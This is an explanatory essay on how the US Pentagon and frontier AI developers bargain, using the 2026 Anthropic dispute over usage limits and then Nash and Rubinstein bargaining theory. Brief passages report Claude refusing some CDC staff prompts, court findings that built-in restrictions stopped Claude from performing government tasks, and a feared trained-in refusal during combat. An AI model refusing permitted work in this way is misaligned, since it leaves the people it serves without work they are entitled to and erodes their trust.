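# Bargaining Power Between a Government and an AI Supplier It Cannot Easily Replace

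## What do governments and frontier AI developers bargain over?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level yet reached. The most relevant American developers here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which have sold to the US military. Their main product is the large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, when given access to other programs, carry out tasks with little supervision. Governments want these models for work ranging from filling in travel forms to proposing targets for air strikes. Few companies can supply them, and some attach conditions, so the terms of sale depend on how badly each side would fare without the other.

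Most of the evidence comes from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded with a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on national security grounds. A district court rejected the designation in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the appeal as ongoing in November.

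### What the government buys, and through whom

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts directly with all four developers, each worth up to $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the terms, which appear in more than 400 pages of documents later released because of a lawsuit. Besides providing access to their best models, the companies promised to build prototypes, train staff, brief officials on where the technology was heading, join tabletop exercises (simulated crises that participants talk through) and forecast the risks of their own next models. Under an amendment of February 2026, OpenAI also places its engineers inside the military, potentially as far forward as the combatant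 commands.

The model a government uses often differs from the public one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. On Claude Gov, a monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see and which do not affect the model's answers. A government would want its own version to avoid problems like one in 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix it.

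Access to a model also depends on security clearance. The Pentagon sorts its computing systems by "Impact Level", and a model approved for one level may be unavailable at the next. Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and level 6 covers information classified up to secret (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received the clearance that lets a company support top secret work.

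A developer can reach the same official by several routes. It can contract directly, as in July 2025. It can go through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Oracle, which are among the eight firms with which the War Department announced agreements for its classified networks. A defence contractor can also build the model into its own product, as Palantir did with Claude in the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform. Another route is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat portal for some three million personnel, which offered Google's Gemini first and did not add ChatGPT or Grok until August 2026. Civilian agencies buy partly through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office.

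Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a developer contracting directly with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model sits inside another firm's platform. In the second case, the developer's rights may depend on a private agreement with the platform's owner, and the government may never have signed the clause the developer cares about. The type of contract also affects a developer's leverage. Ordinary federal contracts follow a rulebook with default dispute procedures, under which the contractor typically has to keep performing and seek money afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which sits outside that rulebook, so the company's protections depended on what it had negotiated.

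### Price and usage terms

The two sides bargain over what the government pays and what it may do with the product. Public documents contain little about price beyond the $200 million ceiling. Spread over two years, that is at most $100 million a year per developer. The Intercept puts the Pentagon's budget at nearly a trillion dollars, so each developer's share is about 0.01 percent, and doubling the price would have little effect on the budget.

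Usage terms are the contract clauses that set out what the customer may and may not do with a model. Such clauses are ordinary, and Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives the examples of technology contracts that limit use in certain countries or industries, or by children. The terms for a general-purpose model sold to an army are unusual in their subject matter, because they can determine whether the model helps to monitor the country's own citizens, or whether it selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

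In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. The clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, without further limits set by the supplier. In his memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

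Where the law clearly forbids a use, a supplier's restriction takes almost nothing away from the government, though it may give the supplier a contractual remedy. The restriction limits the government mainly where a use is lawful or where lawyers disagree about whether it is. Anthropic's objection to the clause on surveillance concerned such uses. The company held that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." Its policy for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and during the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining limits.

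The parties can close a price gap in small steps. Usage terms are harder to divide, but drafting allows some compromise. The contract text in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Days after signing, the parties added a clause that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman reads these limits as resting on legal authorities that the Pentagon itself interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted flat prohibitions that the vendor could enforce. OpenAI replies that later changes would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published extracts are too short to settle this disagreement.

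Governments and AI developers bargain over how limits on use are enforced, as well as over the limits themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon "purely contractual": the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. OpenAI says it runs its model only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls, with its own cleared staff involved. This gives it a technical means of refusal, at least in theory. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document. The Pentagon and OpenAI both say this was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. Even a draft shows that the model's behaviour was under negotiation along with the text of the contract.

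### The vocabulary of bargaining

Economists have a small set of terms for negotiations like these, and a café that buys bread is enough to illustrate them.

The surplus is the total gain from a deal, which is what the product is worth to the buyer minus what it costs the seller to supply. If a loaf is worth $5 to the café and costs the baker $2 to make, the surplus is $3, and the price determines how they share it.

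The disagreement point is what each side gets while there is no deal. If a café and its baker can't agree on terms, the café serves no toast and the baker's oven sits unused. The outside option is the best alternative a side can take by leaving the talks for good, such as the café signing up with a baker in the next town. A side can have a good disagreement point and a poor outside option. A café with a freezer full of bread can sit out a long dispute even if there is no other baker nearby. The Pentagon's disagreement point was similarly good in early 2026, because it already had Claude on its systems and kept using it while the two sides argued over new terms.

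A bilateral monopoly is a market with one seller and one buyer, where the price depends on bargaining, as it would between the only bakery and the only café on an island. A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, who can therefore push down the price or dictate terms, as the café could if the island had five bakeries. Neither describes frontier AI exactly, because several developers compete and they do not depend on defence budgets. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, notes that commercial industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, although the AI firms in Bowne's research saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. On American classified networks, however, the federal government is the only customer.

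Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. For example, a baker buys a special oven to make square loaves for a café, and the café then asks for a discount. Switching cost is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving to another supplier. If a new baker's loaves don't fit the café's toasters, the café has to buy new toasters and waste some bread while the staff learn to use them.

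A pivotal supplier is a seller whose withdrawal would leave the buyer clearly worse off, because no rival offers an equal product in time. A supplier can be irreplaceable for half a year and replaceable afterwards, so its threat to withdraw weakens over time. Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). On September 10, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research and engineering, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model." By then, a little over six months after the break with Anthropic, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

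A supplier can also be more or less pivotal, since a replacement may do the job somewhat worse or do only part of it. Michael claimed that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster, but he was defending the Pentagon's decision, so his remark is weak evidence that the military lost nothing by switching. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, which would hamper any model, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is better than its replacements.

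The Pentagon's requirements affect how pivotal a supplier can become. In the January memorandum, Hegseth demanded the newest models within 30 days of public release, which raises the value of whichever developer is ahead at the time. He also ordered systems with replaceable components, which makes it easier to drop that developer when another overtakes it.

### Who should set the limits

On one view, a supplier may set conditions on a product because it understands that product best. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave" and where they fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. For autonomous weapons, this is close to a manufacturer's warning, because Anthropic judged that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could kill people. The argument from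 expertise is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic's warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended is a technical point, but the claim that the law has fallen behind is a political judgment on which a developer has no special standing. To justify conditions based on that judgment, a supplier has to rely on its ordinary freedom to decide what it will sell and for what purpose.

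The opposing view is that elected governments and the officials who answer to them, not vendors, should decide how the military lawfully uses AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, has argued this most directly. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to national defence and then claim to decide when the country may use its technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a firm becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The institute also warns that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. That risk is smaller for Claude Gov,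 which Anthropic could not access once it was deployed, but the argument about accountability does not depend on it.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei has said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagree about what a usage term is. Anthropic treats it as declining part of the business, while Thayer treats it as control over the customer's conduct. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle such questions, rather than the government and a company in a contract.

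However good its reasons, a supplier will not get its condition accepted if the buyer has equally good alternatives, though it may prevail even with poor reasons if the buyer has none. At a meeting with Anthropic on February 24, 2026, by an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and then pointed out that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

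## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for more than a year before it asked the company to drop them. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans applied throughout, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They stayed in place under the July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million. In August 2025 the company also agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court, quotes some officials calling Claude "far and away the best" model.

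In September 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon now demanded permission for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors to use the model "for all lawful uses", with no restrictions from Anthropic. Hegseth made the same demand of every AI supplier in January.

In response, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and kept only the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. The Pentagon did not compromise on the principle in return, and Hegseth later wrote that its position "has never wavered".

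How much Anthropic gave up depends on how restrictive its original terms were. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) excerpts a podcast interview in which Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled finding 25 pages of restrictions. He said they ruled out using Claude for battlefield management or for defence against a missile attack. If so, the two limits that survived were a small part of the original restrictions. But Michael was speaking to sympathetic hosts, months into a lawsuit, and was describing the contracts as he first found them, not the terms under negotiation in February.

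### The winter negotiations

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, arguing over the two limits and trading draft contract language. The talks were delayed for weeks at first, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, and Michael wrote on January 14 to restart them (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*). Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the proposed limits the next day. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The district court found the private exchanges respectful throughout.

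Much of the later dispute goes back to one conversation. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He seems to have described the same conversation in more detail on the podcast. By that account, he asked about a drone swarm attacking a base full of sleeping soldiers, and Anthropic's side thought they could work something out. He then asked about a hypersonic missile that left two minutes to react, and was told "call me". Anthropic denies that it ever sought an approval role in military operations, and the district court found no evidence that it wanted any restriction beyond the usage terms.

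Both accounts could be partly true. An exception on request is a concession, because it permits something the contract would otherwise forbid. But it is no use to a commander with two minutes to decide, and it gives the supplier a part in the decision. A list of permitted defensive uses in the contract would have covered Michael's missile without a phone call. The reply about the drones suggests that Anthropic was open to something like that.

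Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided against Anthropic. This was unusual in the middle of a negotiation. The Pentagon relied on Claude, and a supplier that wanted to exploit that reliance would keep the buyer unsure how disruptive a switch would be. Amodei's offer made switching easier and so weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. The offer is also hard to reconcile with the later charge by President Trump and Hegseth that the company was trying to "strong-arm" the military.

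Meanwhile, after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had played a part in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but according to Fortune (2026), Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said he wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task during the next such raid, and took that worry to Hegseth. He said that realizing how much they depended on one provider was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership."

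Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used its tools in the operation. Anthropic also could not switch off a model already on the Pentagon's systems. The worry about refusals was better founded, because a developer trains some refusals into a model before delivery. Whether or not these worries were justified, the episode made both the existing arrangement and letting the talks drag on look less safe to the Pentagon.

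By mid-February the dispute was public. Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons and given an interview on the subject to the New York Times. Hegseth had said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported a senior official as saying that everything was on the table, including cutting ties altogether, but acknowledging that the Pentagon would first need "an orderly replacement".

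### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, according to Anthropic, said that he "would love to work with" the company. He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

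Hegseth made two alternative threats. The Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The district court thought these threats contradicted each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. They do conflict as legal findings, but they work together reasonably well as bargaining moves because each would leave Anthropic worse off than losing the contract. Anthropic would either lose other customers or have to supply its product on the Pentagon's terms.

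The second threat is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's remark about other vendors, because a buyer with an equally good product ready to install has no need to compel anyone. Michael said on the podcast that the Pentagon was "single-threaded on this one vendor at the time" and that he needed time to bring in others. So Hegseth was probably right that alternatives existed, but if he meant that they were ready, he was probably wrong or bluffing. Michael also remembered Hegseth giving Anthropic a week, but the undisputed account of the meeting puts the deadline at three days.

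Amodei publicly refused on February 26. In his statement, he accepted that the Pentagon may choose contractors that suit it, but said that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. His reasons were that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with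 the company, including business unrelated to defence. Anthropic would still serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. The phase-out let the Pentagon keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement, which was part of what the law might have secured. The President threatened Anthropic to secure its help with the transition, though Amodei had already offered that help.

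The talks continued after this. On March 2 Michael signed a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable" national security threat, and Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei that he had gone through the latest draft with the department's lawyers, adding, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work "as I am running out of time". Anthropic received notice of the designation later that day.

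The email suggests that the Pentagon's negotiator thought careful drafting could close the remaining gap, and that he was still interested in a deal after the designation. The email alone doesn't show which side had moved. Michael's remark about time may mean that he knew the notice was coming. No agreement followed, and the Pentagon cancelled the $200 million arrangement.

### What the other suppliers signed

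OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department on February 27. OpenAI's contract gives the broad permission that Anthropic had refused. It also addresses the same two subjects, though not necessarily on the terms Anthropic wanted.

Both texts rule out autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI's limit goes no further, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out lethal autonomous warfare altogether. OpenAI's wording would therefore permit a weapon that needs no human control under existing law and policy, however unreliable the model, which is the kind of case Anthropic was worried about.

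On surveillance, the clause that OpenAI and the Pentagon added after public criticism comes closer to Anthropic's position, since on its face it names the use Anthropic objected to. But it bars only intentional surveillance, so it may not cover Anthropic's worry that Claude could collect more than its user intended.

OpenAI may have done better than Anthropic on enforcement, because it says it controls the safety filters around its model. In an internal memorandum of February 27, which later leaked, Amodei called the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer to it, and before the surveillance clause existed. Still, a filter can block a forbidden use only if it can detect it, and an analyst's request to summarise location records may look the same whether the people in them are foreign or American.

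OpenAI obtained weaker contract language than Anthropic had sought but, if its description is right, stronger enforcement mechanisms. It also accepted the principle the Pentagon cared about most, that the law, rather than the vendor, sets the limits on use.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms for its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because the designation still barred it from Pentagon contracts. The announcement is good evidence that the Pentagon could find willing sellers, but the number eight overstates its choice of models because several of the firms mainly provide the computers on which other companies' models run. The announcement is also poor evidence about terms, since a firm can accept an "any lawful use" clause and still negotiate side language like OpenAI's, which a list of signatories would not show.

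### The end of the commercial relationship

The Pentagon had not finished removing Claude when the six-month phase-out period expired at the end of August. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), published on March 17, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products that the military was then using in its operations in Iran. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on September 10 that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

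Pentagon officials showed no sign of wanting Anthropic back, and Michael described the transition as "great". In early September, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented publicly on Anthropic, Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Other parts of the government were friendlier, and several held talks with Anthropic about its newer model, Mythos.

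The litigation could change Anthropic's legal status without restoring its sales to the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. But Anthropic has never asked a court to make the Pentagon buy Claude, and it accepts that the department may choose its contractors.

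### The government's account

The government's basic claim is that it declined to depend on a product whose maker reserved the right to decide how it could be used. Michael compared Claude to military aircraft, pointing out that Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the Pentagon where it may fly their planes. In April, after an early ruling in the government's favour, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued similarly in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are to be part of its sensitive systems. He added that operational control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

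In his memorandum of March 2, Michael described how, in his view, an ordinary contract dispute had become a security threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and then claimed an approval role in operations. In the final weeks, by his account, it had used the talks for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, although the contract clearly allowed that use. Michael concluded that the military would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

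This argument holds even though Anthropic had no back door into Claude, as the government has largely conceded. A company that trains its values into a model could also train in a refusal, and the military might learn of it only during combat. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit accepted this concern in its September decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On this view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about AI regulation.

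The account works best as a reason to stop buying from Anthropic. It explains less well why the Pentagon kept using a supposedly untrustworthy model for more than six months, during a war, or why its negotiator, Michael, was still exchanging drafts with a "hostile" supplier. The lack of a ready replacement could explain the continued use. The continued negotiation is harder to explain, unless Michael thought a signed agreement would remove most of the danger, which would mean that the danger came mainly from the terms.

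### Failure, influence or punishment

Anthropic's refusal did not get the company what it asked for, which was to keep selling to the Pentagon with two limits in place. It lost the contract, and within about seven months the Pentagon had replaced it with other suppliers, who took over the classified work. Hegseth had predicted in February that he could manage with other vendors, and he was right, though it took longer than his deadline implied.

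Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid taking part in uses it thought wrong. It told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose" of the company. The refusal achieved that aim, since the Pentagon never got Claude on "any lawful use" terms. But this kind of success does more for the seller's conscience than for anyone under surveillance, because the Pentagon can use another company's model for the same job.

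The refusal arguably also improved the terms for others. Anthropic had led people to judge any military AI contract by its terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within days of replacing Anthropic, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon for a clause on surveillance. Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Michael sent his "very close" email the same week, so the Pentagon seems to have been willing then to put something in writing on the disputed subjects.

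This influence was probably real but small. OpenAI's original contract already had a limit on autonomous weapons, so the added clause is the only visible change after the refusal and the outcry. The Pentagon also gave up little by accepting the clause if it had no plans to conduct surveillance that it would itself describe as intentional and domestic. It is also impossible to know what OpenAI would have signed if Anthropic had given in. OpenAI might have asked for the same words, or it might have asked for nothing, with no rival holding out and no public argument.

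The district court took the third view, that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The best evidence is that the sanctions went far beyond what changing suppliers required. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, accepted Amodei's help with the transition and bought from someone else. Instead, Hegseth announced on social media that every military contractor must end all business with Anthropic, before his officials had finished the paperwork. He and Trump attacked the company's "arrogance" and its politics. Anthropic estimated that the full measures, if they stood, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the disputed contract.

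The court also drew on a later filing in which the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. The court took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been sanctioned even if it had accepted the terms on February 27, which would mean the ultimatum was never a real offer. That inference seems too strong. Hegseth had told Anthropic that agreement would avert the designation, and lawyers defending a decision months later may give reasons that played little part in it. The March 4 email suggests that a deal was still possible, and the court itself thought the government might have quietly made one after punishing the company in public.

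The designation could serve as both punishment and bargaining. Until February 27, threatening it was a way to make Anthropic sign. Once Anthropic had refused, carrying out the threat could do little to change the company's position, but it showed every other AI developer negotiating with the Pentagon what could happen if they refused. Trade associations for government contractors told the district court that their members now feared the same treatment. That fear gives a supplier a reason to accept terms it would otherwise have contested, whether or not Hegseth intended that effect.

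## How does bargaining theory divide the gains between one seller and one buyer?

Suppose an AI model is worth $100 million to a government and costs a firm $20 million to supply. The surplus is $80 million, and any price between $20 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off than no deal. At $30 million the government takes most of the gain, and at $90 million the firm does. If ten firms sold identical models, they would undercut one another until the price came close to $20 million. With one seller and one buyer there is no such pressure, so the price could fall anywhere in the range.

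Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, illustrated the problem with Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. The two have to agree on both a wage and an amount of work. Both men would want to change many of the possible contracts, for instance by adding an hour of work at a wage that suits each of them. Eventually they reach a contract that neither can improve for himself without making the other worse off. But many contracts fit that description, some much better for Crusoe and others for Friday, and self-interest gives them no reason to agree on one rather than another. Edgeworth concluded that "contract without competition is indeterminate", and that competition or ethical motives would have to determine which contract they choose.

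Toxvaerd explains in *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* that Arthur Bowley found a similar problem in trade between two firms in the 1920s. At a given price, the seller and the buyer usually want to trade different quantities. Even if they agree on the quantity, they still disagree about the price, because it determines who gets the profit. Economists often avoided this problem by assuming that one firm names the price and the other takes it as given. This produces a definite answer, but whoever makes the assumption has already decided which firm has the power. Ståhl (1979) notes that the model usually named after Bowley is one of these determinate models, but credits it to Knut Wicksell.

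When a government buys AI, usage terms work much like quantity in Bowley's problem. They affect the deal's total value, and the price then divides that value between the government and the supplier.

### Nash's solution

Economists long attributed the outcome to "bargaining ability", according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) instead calculated what two people should expect from a negotiation if they are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He assumed that they would not settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off, and that they would gain equally if their positions were mirror images. He also assumed that their choice would stay the same if some deals they would not have chosen anyway were ruled out, or if either person's satisfaction were measured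 on a different scale.

Only one rule meets all these conditions. The two sides choose the deal with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the deal is worth to each side, and d₁ and d₂ are what each gets at the disagreement point. In the example, both sides get nothing without a deal, so at a price p the product is (100 − p) × (p − 20). The product is 1,500 at a price of 50 and 1,200 at a price of 80. It reaches its maximum of 1,600 at a price of 60, where each side gains 40.

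The equal split depends on each side valuing every extra dollar the same. A side that is more afraid of ending up with nothing gets less. For example, a small firm that badly needs the contract may value its first few million far more than the last few. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its profit, Nash's rule gives it only about 27 of the 80, at a price of 47.

Income that a firm would earn with or without a deal does not change its gain from the deal. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to businesses whether or not it has a Pentagon contract, so those sales add the same amount to its income either way. They still help it bargain, as the last example suggests, because a firm with many other customers has less reason to fear losing the deal. If computing power were so scarce that serving the government meant turning away another customer, the lost sale would also matter,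 but it would count as part of the cost of supply.

### The advantage of patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) adds the haggling that Nash left out. Two sides take turns proposing a division. The side that receives an offer either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next offer. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but both sides lose by waiting.

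Suppose that waiting one round makes any gain worth 10 percent less to each side, and that the government makes the first offer. It has to give the firm only as much as the firm could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. Let x be the share that goes to whichever side is making the offer. The firm's own offer would bring it x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. The government therefore offers 0.9x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − 0.9x, and x is about 0.53. The government gets 42 of the 80 and the firm gets 38, at a price of 58. The firm accepts at once because it would gain nothing by refusing.

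The same reasoning works when one side is less patient. Let δ₁ be the fraction of a gain's value that survives one round of waiting for the side that makes the first offer, and δ₂ the fraction for the other side. In the form that Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, gives, the first proposer's share is:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the firm loses 20 percent a round while the government still loses 10, the government gets 57 of the 80 when it makes the first offer and 51 when the firm does. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split depends only on how impatient each side is. A firm that loses value twice as fast as the government then gets a third of the surplus, at a price of about 47. When both are equally impatient, the result approaches Nash's equal split.

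Rubinstein also considered a version in which each round costs each side a fixed sum, such as lawyers' fees. The side with the lower cost takes the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, even if its cost is only a dollar lower. It is hard to believe that a one-dollar difference in legal fees could decide who gets $80 million, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the amounts.

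In the Anthropic talks, delay did little harm to either side at first. The Pentagon kept using Claude under the old terms and Anthropic kept its customer, which may help explain why weeks passed without progress. Hegseth's deadline of February 27 changed this. In a one-round version of Rubinstein's game, whoever makes the offer takes everything, because the other side can only accept or get nothing. So each side wants to convince the other that its latest offer is final. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about such claims, because the other side can treat a final offer as bluster unless walking away would be in the proposer's interest. Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei on March 4, so the Pentagon's offer had not been quite final. By then, however, Hegseth had carried out his threat of sanctions, and sanctions are a separate source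 of bargaining power.

### When a rival offer matters

Now suppose that a second firm offers a somewhat worse model that would leave the government with a gain of 30 after paying for it. Under the outside option principle, this offer does not improve the government's terms with the first firm. The government already expects a gain of 40 from that firm, so it would be worse off leaving for 30, and the firm knows this.

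If the rival offer is worth 55, the government's threat to leave is credible. The firm has to give the government 55 to keep it, so the price falls from 60 to 45. The firm does not have to give more than that, so it keeps the remaining 25. If the rival offer is worth more than 80, the firm cannot match it without selling below cost, and the government buys from the rival. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton proved this result for alternating offers between two equally patient sides, either of which can leave after refusing an offer.

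Many people would calculate differently. They would treat the rival offer as the government's disagreement point, give the government that amount first, and divide whatever is left. Economists call this splitting the difference. With a rival worth 30, it leaves 50 to divide, so the government gets 30 plus 25. The two methods give these results:

| Rival offer worth | Outside option principle: price | Government / firm | Splitting the difference: price | Government / firm |
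|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 / 40 | 60 | 40 / 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 / 40 | 45 | 55 / 25 |
| 55 | 45 | 55 / 25 | 32.5 | 67.5 / 12.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 / 0 | 20 | 80 / 0 |
| More than 80 | No deal | – | No deal | – |

The methods also differ on when a government benefits from cultivating other suppliers. If the two sides split the difference, the government gains half of every improvement in the rival offer, however poor that offer is. Under the outside option principle, raising a rival offer from 10 to 35 does not improve the government's terms, but the government gains the full amount of any improvement between 40 and 80.

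The right method depends on why the two sides settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared a version of their model in which the sides settle because they dislike waiting with one in which they settle because they fear the talks will break down. When these pressures are small, both versions lead to Nash's solution, as long as each uses the right disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that if impatience drives the talks, the disagreement point is what each side gets while they are still arguing. In a wage dispute, that is what the union and the employer live on during the strike, not what they could earn by parting for good.

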